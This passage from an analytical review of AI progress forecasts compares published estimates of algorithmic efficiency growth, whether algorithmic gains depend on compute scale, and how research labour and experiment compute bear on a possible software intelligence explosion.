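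If the true share in January 2025 was only 10%, automation has risen faster than the midpoint curve implies. In that case 1/v is about 1.4, just below Kwa's range, and 99% automation would arrive in 2028. Kwa recommends repeated studies of how much AI speeds up the same kind of work, which would estimate this slope better than two guesses a year apart.

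## How fast software efficiency is improving

Any forecast with an explicit software term needs a figure for how fast software efficiency is growing now. Cotra assumed about 1.3x a year and Kwa 5x. The measurements vary even more. In a February 2026 review, Epoch AI found error bars that together run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Much of the spread is noise, but some of it exists because researchers call three different quantities "algorithmic progress".

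### Catch-up, frontier and post-training progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. If a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and another matches it a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress was 10x that year. Researchers can measure this directly from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute.

Frontier progress is the improvement that better software brings to the strongest model a developer can train with a given amount of compute. To express this improvement as a compute saving, researchers have to know how much compute the old software would have needed to reach the new capability. Nobody runs that experiment, so they extrapolate from models of different sizes that share the same data and algorithms.

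Catch-up progress can be faster or slower than frontier progress, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. Catch-up may be faster because developers can distil larger models, and because they learn from a rival's success that the goal is reachable. But frontier progress can look large if extra compute adds little capability at the frontier, because the old software would then have needed an enormous amount of compute to match the new models.

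Post-training means improving a model after its main training run, for example with reinforcement learning. It is often combined with letting the model compute for longer when it answers. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained roughly 10x in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks, and describes this as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some tests. Nobody has turned such gains into a reliable yearly rate, because developers publish little about how much compute post-training uses.

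Run-time compute complicates the measurement, as two models from Alibaba's Qwen series show. Qwen3-30B-A3B, used as a reasoning model, overtook Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months after the older model's release, with about a tenth of the training compute. That is a training efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year. But MIRI notes that the newer model costs more to use because it generates far more text for each answer, which offsets part of the saving in training.

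### The 2024 study of language models

The 8-month halving time that many forecasts use comes from Ho and colleagues, who measured pre-training alone, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. They collected more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023 and spanning more than 8 OOMs of training compute. For each one they recorded how well it predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data both become more effective every year:

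error = A ÷ (N × e^(aY))^p + B ÷ (D × e^(bY))^q

N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and Y the number of years since a reference date. The rates a and b describe software progress, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The sum of a and b is the growth rate of effective compute, which gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten best together gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

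The main weakness is that models grew larger over the same years that software improved, so the data can't cleanly separate the two causes. Extrapolating the fitted trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given time. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, wrote in Epoch AI's review that relaxing this assumption might make the growth rate up to nine times slower, an objection he credits to Parker Whitfill. A later calculation with updated data left the central estimate at about 3x a year but widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

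*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) addresses the assumption about developers by giving each one its own term in the regression, separate from the progress they all share. It finds that scaling is the main driver of progress at the frontier. The regression excludes reasoning models because the data don't include the compute they use when answering.

Forecasters still rely on the older figure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of 6x a year but uses 3x to calculate the growth rate of effective compute, to be deliberately conservative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also takes its rate from a 2024 study.

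### Newer measurements

The 6x estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two before models score close to 100%, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Each model has a capability score and each benchmark has a difficulty score, chosen so that the difference between them predicts the model's result on that benchmark. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

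They then assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the software. The average k across three families of four Llama models each is 0.168. Among models at the capability frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

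The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only 12 models. If extra compute adds little capability, software must explain more of the progress. The rate is 4x a year when k is estimated from Llama 2 alone and 20x when it is estimated from Llama 3.1 alone. Including the confidence intervals, the range is 1x to 50x. Estimating k from every model with known compute lowers the rate to 2.7x, but Ho, Denain and colleagues think this method is biased downwards because it attributes some of the gains from better software to compute.

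MIRI used a simpler method to measure catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025. It measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and set a threshold every five points. For each threshold, it found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. The median slope is 16x a year, and a weighted average is 57x, which MIRI rounds to 60x. Overall, MIRI expected progress of 20x in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

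Each line passes through only a few models, and the slopes range from 2x to 30,000x a year. One line starts with xAI's Grok 3 and includes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week later with far less estimated compute. As MIRI acknowledges, software did not improve by an order of magnitude that week. Removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model lowers the weighted average to 44x but leaves the median at 16x, so the median is the better figure. The index also includes tasks that require software tools, which few developers trained for in 2023, so older models look worse. A commenter who raised several such objections still agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress.

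But catch-up progress isn't always fast. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, which is only about 2.5x a year. Low thresholds may be part of the reason. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that early models can reach an easy threshold with a modest increase in compute, which leaves less of the improvement to attribute to software.

The cost of running AI has also fallen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. It attributes about 3x a year to algorithms, after limiting the comparison to open models to remove the effect of changing profit margins and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. The price per token, the unit of text companies bill by, is a poor substitute because newer models often use many more tokens to do the same work. MIRI calculates that the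 price per token fell about 82x a year at a fixed score.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this 3x with the 2024 study's 8-month halving time and a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three figures are close, but their agreement is weak confirmation because the 2024 study covers pre-training, while *The Price of Progress* covers the cost of using finished models.

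### Epoch AI's 2026 estimate and two lower results

In the February review, Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, was 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This is a judgement about the literature, and he says it might change from day to day. One of his checks gives a lower figure of 2x to 5x a year. It compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, which used about as much training compute but scored much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The estimate is based on how other GPT models' scores rise with compute.

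In an earlier comment, quoted by Eli Lifland in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Ho guessed that pre-training progress had recently been somewhat below 3x. If both of Ho's guesses are right, most of the increase to 10x comes from post-training. Lifland's own best guess in that piece was about 6.3x.

A rate of 10x per year implies a million-fold gain over the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though their designs don't look that different. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data and from improvements that save more compute in larger training runs.

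*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public text collections, with one representative recipe and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Using both reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57x a year, compared with the 44-fold reduction expected if the two savings were fully independent.

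That is the slowest recent estimate and also the best controlled, since the same team trained every model. It is probably too low for frontier models, because the experiment leaves out post-training and synthetic data, tests the models on easy questions, and uses runs too small to benefit from some of the newer techniques. The experiment may overstate the gains from filtering data, however, because small models have less capacity to waste on poor text than large ones.

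Slow progress also appears in a much larger set of models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest scores that models reach for a given amount of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tasks, limits estimated from earlier models still described later ones well. The limit kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with a single rate of 10x or more across all tasks, though a limit set by the best models can stay the same while typical models catch up with it.

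### The rates side by side

The next table converts these figures to yearly factors and compares them with the rates that forecasters assume. The entry for Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is its central rate after applying the transfer multiplier.

| Yearly factor | OOMs a year | Measured or estimated by | Assumed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 0.11 | – | Cotra |
| 1.4x | 0.15 | – | Davidson, before automation |
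| 1.6x | 0.20 | *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (small models) | – |
| 1.7x | 0.23 | Hernandez and Brown (image classification) | GATE |
| 1.8x | 0.27 | – | Direct Approach |
| 2.7x | 0.43 | Ho and colleagues (pre-training) | – |
| 3x | 0.48 | *The Price of Progress* (running models) | Crox's rerun of Davidson |
| 4x | 0.60 | Amodei | Eth and Davidson |
| 5x | 0.70 | – | Kwa |
| 6x | 0.78 | Ho, Denain and colleagues (frontier) | – |
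| 10x | 1.00 | Epoch AI (all training) | – |
| 16x | 1.20 | MIRI, median (catch-up) | Davidson and Houlden (value to research) |
| 57x | 1.76 | MIRI, weighted average (catch-up) | – |

If software efficiency grows 1.3x a year, it takes 35 years to gain 4 orders of magnitude, which is GATE's default ceiling. At 3x it takes 8.4 years, at 6x 5.1 years, and at 16x 3.3 years. The disagreement at the low end matters most, because going from 1.3x to 3x shortens the time by almost 27 years, while going from 6x to 16x shortens it by less than two.

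The differences shrink if physical compute is growing too. If it grows 4x a year, effective compute increases by 4 orders of magnitude in 5.6 years at the slowest of these software rates and in 2.2 years at the fastest.

### Which rate a forecast needs

Cotra's model and the Direct Approach estimate when a developer can first train a system more capable than any that exists, so they need the frontier rate. Using MIRI's 16x would assume that developers can save compute by learning from a stronger model, which by definition nobody has yet. Catch-up progress is the right measure for estimating how soon other developers can reproduce a capability after the first one reaches it.

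The Direct Approach also lowers its compute requirement because there may be ways to automate research that take less compute than imitating human text. Reinforcement learning is plausibly one such way, so using a rate of software progress that includes all post-training gains could count some of the same compute savings twice.

Davidson's model and GATE use software efficiency both to determine which tasks AI can do and to calculate how many copies a stock of chips can run. The first use requires the rate at which training efficiency improves at the frontier. The second requires the rate at which the cost of running an AI of fixed ability falls, and the 3x in *The Price of Progress* is the closest match. If developers make models more capable by having them compute for longer, the two rates diverge, and a forecast that uses one rate for both will predict too many AI workers.

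The AI Futures Model also uses the past rate to convert time horizons into a compute requirement. Time horizons describe finished models, so the rate has to include post-training. An error in the rate partly cancels out, because a rate that is too high raises the requirement but also speeds up forecast progress toward it. This cancellation fails if growth in physical compute changes, since the forecast then attributes too much of the past progress to software.

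Models that derive the returns to research from past data need a rate of efficiency improvement that covers the same years and activities as their measure of research effort. If a forecaster divides a recent rate of 10x, much of it from better data, by the growth in the number of algorithm researchers, they credit those researchers with work that data suppliers did. Davidson and Houlden's 16x matches MIRI's number, but the two aren't comparable because Davidson and Houlden's measures value to research. It corresponds to only about 4x a year in training efficiency.

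### Evidence that would narrow the range

The most useful evidence would come from retraining models from different years at several scales. The small-model experiment did this up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Manifund's *Distinguishing progress in data and algorithms*, a funding proposal, proposes running old and new algorithms on old and new data at several scales. It also proposes using one fixed recipe to train models on each year's data from 2014 to 2026, and comparing models trained on text generated by weaker and stronger AI systems. That last comparison would help separate catch-up progress from frontier progress by showing how much a student model gains from a better teacher.

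More families of models that share a recipe would improve the estimate of k, on which the 6x figure depends. For post-training, outsiders need developers to disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, generating synthetic data, and training the larger models that smaller ones learn from.

MIRI's forecast is also easy to test. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. MIRI predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and the critical commenter predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold reduction. Checking these predictions requires scores on the 2025 version of the index and reliable compute estimates for small models. Even a clear result would establish only the catch-up rate.

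## Whether an algorithmic gain depends on the scale of compute

A yearly rate of software progress, whether 3x or 10x, rests on the assumption that better software reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. The identity E = C × S includes this assumption, because S has one value in a given year regardless of C.

Every model in this comparison with an explicit software term gives software efficiency a single value for all scales of compute. These include Cotra's anchors, the Direct Approach, Davidson's takeoff model, GATE, the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model. In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon also depends only on the product C × S. Davidson and the GATE team both acknowledge exceptions but leave them out of their equations. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, knows of no takeoff model that counts growth in training compute as a source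 of software progress. Davidson and Houlden come closest, because they lower r to account for hardware staying at the same scale, but their model still uses one value of software efficiency for all scales.

### Two scaling curves

Suppose that an old method's loss, a measure of its errors, falls as C^(−a), and a new method's as C^(−b), with equal constants. Loss here means the part above the minimum that no model can get below. With compute C, the new method reaches a loss of C^(−b). To match it, the old method needs an amount C′ such that C′^(−a) = C^(−b), so C′ = C^(b/a). The compute saving is therefore

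C′ ÷ C = C^(b/a − 1)

Unequal constants multiply the saving by a fixed factor but don't affect how fast it grows. The table shows what happens when a developer adopts the new method once and then only adds compute:

| b/a | Change in the saving per OOM of compute | Apparent software progress a year, compute growing 4x | Same, compute growing 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.79x | 0.87x | 0.96x |
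| 1.0 | none | none | none |
| 1.1 | 1.26x | 1.15x | 1.04x |
| 1.2 | 1.58x | 1.32x | 1.08x |
| 1.39 | 2.4x | 1.7x | 1.2x |

With b/a at 1.1, growth in compute alone adds about 15% a year to measured software efficiency, even without new ideas. The saving is real, since the old method would need that much more compute, but it stops growing when training runs stop getting larger.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the 8-month halving time from the 2024 study of language models is mostly an artefact of this kind. This doesn't follow from the two curves alone, because a regression comparing models with equal compute from different years would show no progress after the new method arrived. But in the 2024 data, compute and time rose together, and the equation had no term for a changing slope.

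### Tracing the gain to particular algorithms

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., November 2025) tries to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. Its first experiments were ablations, which replaced one part of a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

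Most of the changes saved little compute. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input, saved 1.17x, and newer schedules for the size of training steps saved less than 5%. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps signals in the network at a steady size, saved 1.87x. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings from four changes gives 3.4x, but the four together saved only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other papers for changes they couldn't test at this size, such as mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. Even with these estimates, they could explain a gain of less than 100x at small scale.

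They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. The fitted exponents are 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, which give the ratio of 1.39 in the table. A Transformer with its parts reverted to 2017 versions has an exponent of 0.089, which is close to 0.093, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the later changes as independent of scale. If the small difference were real, the newer parts' advantage would grow about 1.1x per OOM of compute.

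The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that most of any increase go into parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, finding that both should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from Chinchilla's scaling law without testing it experimentally. Their formula gives a compute saving of 2.6x at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost nothing at 10¹⁹ and about 9x at 2 × 10²³.

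That last figure is where the trend for notable models stood in 2025, well below the largest runs. At that scale, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a total gain over the LSTM of 21,400x. Switching to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule accounts for 846x and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10x, which together make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The paper's conference abstract gives a total of 6,930x for 2012 to 2023, or 2.23x a year, with close to 90% from scale-dependent changes.

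The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in compute, which grows every year. Compared with LSTMs, the series becomes 63% more efficient each year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, its advantage stays at twofold, so the measured rate is zero.

This matters for Cotra and Davidson because they state their compute requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms. Transformers were already standard by then, so their growing advantage over LSTMs does not count as progress toward either requirement. The later Chinchilla correction does count, and by the formula its benefit grows about 2.4-fold between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

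### How well the result holds up

Ho objects mainly to the extrapolation, which covers five orders of magnitude for Transformers and more than six for LSTMs, whose training runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. A sensitivity analysis in the study starts from a lower central estimate of 3,360x for the total gain. It changes the gap between the LSTM and Transformer scaling exponents by a quarter in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total then ranges from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total across this range, so their large share is more certain than the size of the total.

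Poor tuning could also have exaggerated the gap. Switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. They accept that LSTMs might scale better with more thorough tuning.

Earlier evidence on slopes is mixed. According to their review, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech, but Hestness and colleagues (2017) found no difference between LSTMs and another recurrent design. Whitfill and colleagues found similar slopes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which supports using a single multiplier among recent models. But both families are Transformers, so the comparison couldn't have detected an effect of switching to Transformers,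 the change that matters most in Gundlach's results.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) had already divided improvements into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. It puts the Transformer and mixture-of-experts in the first group but credits much of the progress to the second, which includes layer normalisation and rotary embeddings (which encode each word's position). Gundlach and colleagues measured a smaller gain from rotary embeddings, 44% rather than 70%. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a post about the earlier study, adds multi-query attention to the first group. This technique saves memory, which hardly mattered for the small models researchers tested it on in 2019 but became important as models grew.

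Work from 2026 mostly strengthens the case for scale dependence. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares an ordinary Transformer with a design that gains parameters during training. The researchers fitted scaling curves between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, then trained the new design with eight times the top of that range. The result fell on the predicted curve, and the new design's advantage widens with scale. This extends the evidence well beyond the compute Gundlach's team used, though the test covers less than one order of magnitude beyond the fitted range. Switching to more educational text, by contrast, improved results by a constant factor, as the standard assumption predicts.

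Gundlach and colleagues may also have been wrong to class mixture-of-experts as scale-independent, with a fixed saving of 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. One estimates 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is too large a disagreement to settle the size of the saving. Counting mixture-of-experts as scale-dependent, with a saving of 7x, would raise the scale-dependent share of the 2025 total from 91% to about 98%.

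Cunningham and colleagues consider Gundlach's results conclusive evidence against a constant multiplier. That conclusion is fair for LSTMs and Transformers, because the gap between them widens as compute grows within the range of the experiments. It is less clear for recent progress as a whole, much of which came from data and post-training. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the year before his February review without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably depends on scale, since a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success, but finds no conclusive evidence.

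The newer estimate of 6x a year also assumes a constant slope, so it doesn't settle whether algorithmic gains depend on the scale of compute. Testing that assumption would require comparing how much capability improved at several fixed amounts of compute, which Ho, Denain and colleagues leave to future work.

### Gains that shrink as models grow

When b is smaller than a, a new method's advantage shrinks with scale. If b/a is 0.9, a technique that cuts compute use by a factor of 1.5 at 10²² FLOP breaks even before 10²⁴, and at 10²⁶ it needs 1.7 times as much compute as the old method. The faster training procedures in Ma's comparison may follow this pattern. Forethought cites another case. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

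Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas may work only at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time, so an early test could have led researchers to drop reasoning training, one of the most valuable ideas of recent years.

Both kinds of error make experiment compute more important. A test at 10²⁴ FLOP uses as much compute as a hundred tests at 10²² FLOP, and a company with plentiful AI researchers but a fixed stock of chips can't run many tests at the larger scale. This supports Whitfill and Wu's alternative measure, which counts experiments near the size of the largest training run.

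Researchers can save some of this compute by training a series of small models and extrapolating the curve, which worked in the model-growth experiment. But the Chinchilla correction shows how this can fail. By Gundlach's formula, someone who tested it at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would have seen a 2.6x saving disappear and might have abandoned a change that saves 9x at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction came only in 2022 because it made little difference until training runs were huge and because finding it required many expensive runs.

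### Consequences for the forecasts

In a fixed-trend model, slower compute growth delays the date only by slowing C. If algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower compute growth also slows S. If gains grew with compute as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does, software progress from that one source would fall from 1.7x to 1.2x a year when compute growth fell from 4x to 1.5x a year. This could add to the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues predict from having less compute for experiments. Both effects are inferences, since frontier developers have not yet gone through a long slowdown in compute growth.

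Forethought uses Gundlach's results to estimate how much slower progress would have been at constant scale. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the compute trend, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The other changes in the study together give a roughly threefold gain at that scale, or about 1.14x a year, excluding changes in data. The small-model experiment that varied both recipes and data found a gain of 1.57x a year at 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is the most direct measurement of progress at fixed compute, though at a scale far below the frontier.

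If this carries over to large models, a legal limit on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than a fixed trend implies. Forethought also concludes that governments would find it hard to restrain algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would notice.

Research-driven models may overstate the returns to research if the measured rate of algorithmic progress includes gains that came from larger training runs. Suppose that research effort doubles and software efficiency triples every year, so that r appears to be 1.6. If 1.7x of the tripling comes from using the same algorithms at larger scale, research accounts for only the other 1.75x, and r is about 0.8. Progress would then slow down after full automation instead of accelerating. The arithmetic shows that this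 correction lowers r, but its size is unknown because nobody has separated the two sources of gains in a current frontier rate. Davidson and Houlden already reduce their estimate of r from 3 to 1.7, which is almost as large a reduction in proportion, so applying the full correction to their final value would count much of the effect twice.

A feedback loop on fixed compute would also start more slowly than the measured rate suggests. Ho thinks this makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, even after accounting for his faster estimate of current progress, which makes one more likely. He doesn't think it rules one out, partly because AI researchers might improve data or reinforcement learning environments without larger runs.

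Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the pessimistic extreme with a model in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In the model's units, software efficiency can't usefully exceed training compute, C, so effective compute can't exceed C². This limit rises with the size of training runs, and none of the published forecasts includes one like it. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because developers kept making runs larger. AI researchers working with fixed compute might look for different improvements, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent.

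Forethought adds that if each new scale of compute makes a different set of improvements available, past rates of algorithmic progress are a weaker guide to future rates, which could be faster or slower. An intelligence explosion that began with training runs of 10³² FLOP could produce many algorithms that would be useless at 10²⁷ FLOP. This is speculative, and the evidence so far from fixed-compute experiments favours slower progress.

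## Whether research effort can sustain faster progress

With AI doing all the research and a fixed stock of chips, software progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to software R&D (r) are high enough and AI labour can make up for the lack of growth in experiment compute. Few studies have tried to measure either factor, and forecasters have to choose values for both. Forethought, for example, draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

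### Estimates of r

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's law to five kinds of software. Computer chess has the best data. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, they converted 255 measurements of playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing time. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes. They added random noise to the law, including occasional jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. They then used maximum likelihood to find the parameters that made the observed history most likely. This gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

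For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They started from a very broad prior for r, with a 90% interval of 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on each field's average rate. They measured research input by the number of authors on relevant papers in OpenAlex, a publication database. The chess interval below comes from the standard error of the chess estimate.

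| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | – | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

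Epoch AI's summary describes none of these results as significantly different from 1, but the interval for logic solvers is entirely above 1. That field also has the weakest measure of progress. Erdil and his co-authors inferred the two-year doubling time by combining Moore's law with another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to its chess estimate because chess has the best data. But that estimate measures research effort by the number of tests, which is closer to a count of experiments than of researchers. It is therefore weak evidence about what happens when labour multiplies but the computing power for tests does not.

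### Why r is hard to identify

For Stockfish, dividing the two growth rates (55% by 23%) gives 2.4, almost three times the maximum likelihood estimate. This shortcut works only if both series have grown steadily for long enough, and few series are long enough to check this.

Choosing a measure of research input is harder. A count of researchers leaves out better equipment, ideas from neighbouring fields and growth in experiment compute. It can also include too many people or too few. The vision estimate implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months, but if the number who advanced the frontier doubled every nine months, r would be 1. Progress can also increase research input, because a promising field attracts researchers.

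When efficiency and research input both grow exponentially, the data can't show how much research input affects efficiency. Erdil and colleagues demonstrate this with productivity in the US economy, which has a correlation of 0.974 with research input. Because of this correlation, 67 years of data provide about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. The data don't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that researchers had no effect on productivity.

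The effects of staff and compute are also hard to separate at AI companies, because the two have grown together. Suppose staff doubles every year, compute grows 3.3x and software efficiency triples. If labour is the only input that matters, r is about 1.6 and automated research accelerates. If labour and compute have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, r is about 1.2. But with compute fixed, automated research increases only the labour input, which halves the effective r to about 0.6, below the 1 needed for acceleration. Both assumptions fit the past equally well. Labour would need a weight of about 75% for progress to accelerate.

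Spending can help estimate the weights, because if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals its weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. Giving labour a weight of one third lowers the figure to about 0.4. However, companies may misjudge what each input is worth, and the weights may change once labour is abundant.

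### Whether labour can replace experiment compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If companies minimise costs, the elasticity is the slope in

ln(K ÷ H) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ p)

where K is research compute, H is staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute.

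The first specification measures research compute in operations and estimates σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest training run, which adds training compute to the regression. It estimates σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

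The answers differ because the price of compute relative to researchers' wages falls in one specification and rises in the other. Measured per operation, compute became much cheaper relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which means they were substituting compute for researchers. But frontier training runs grew so fast that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on compute even as it became relatively more expensive, which is how they behave when they can't replace it with more researchers.

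It is hard to tell from the data which of the two specifications is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first were right, adding training compute shouldn't change the result, but it changes the result completely. However, they had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The added variable therefore partly explains the outcome by construction, and the number of frontier experiments is constant by assumption. The one-third figure is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Getting the level of the ratio wrong wouldn't bias the results, but a change in the ratio over the decade could bias both.

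In one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks, which calculates compute prices differently, the first specification gives a σ of 0.89. A σ below 1 puts an upper limit on research effort, so this check matters more than they suggest when they describe the results as similar throughout. With equal weights, the limit is about 300 times the starting level, high enough to allow a long acceleration before research effort reaches it.

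Even a much lower limit would allow a large speedup. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times faster. He also quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of σ.

### Whether AI can do research with less compute

Forecasters who expect acceleration reply that the need for compute isn't fixed. Forethought points to efficiency gains in experiments. These gains address the first specification but not the second, in which better software doesn't allow more frontier-sized experiments.

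A stronger reply is that researchers may not need frontier-sized experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a multiplier for how much researchers can learn from small ones. If researchers can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. A constant multiplier doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but one that keeps rising as AI researchers improve would relieve the bottleneck.

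Some historical evidence suggests that finding important algorithms can take little compute. A commenter on Epoch AI's post about algorithms and scale notes that researchers first found the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention with about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly seven orders of magnitude below current frontier runs. Henry Josephson, who wrote the post, instead concludes from the same advances that the improvements most valuable at scale take the most compute to find and validate. The commenter is right about discovery, but a list of successes leaves out the ideas that looked equally good in small tests and later failed. A company needs to tell which ideas will work at scale before it commits to a large run.

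Lifland expects that research would shift to problems that need fewer chips. Past data can't show whether this would happen, because companies had little reason to look for such problems while their compute was growing.

### Limits on parallel work

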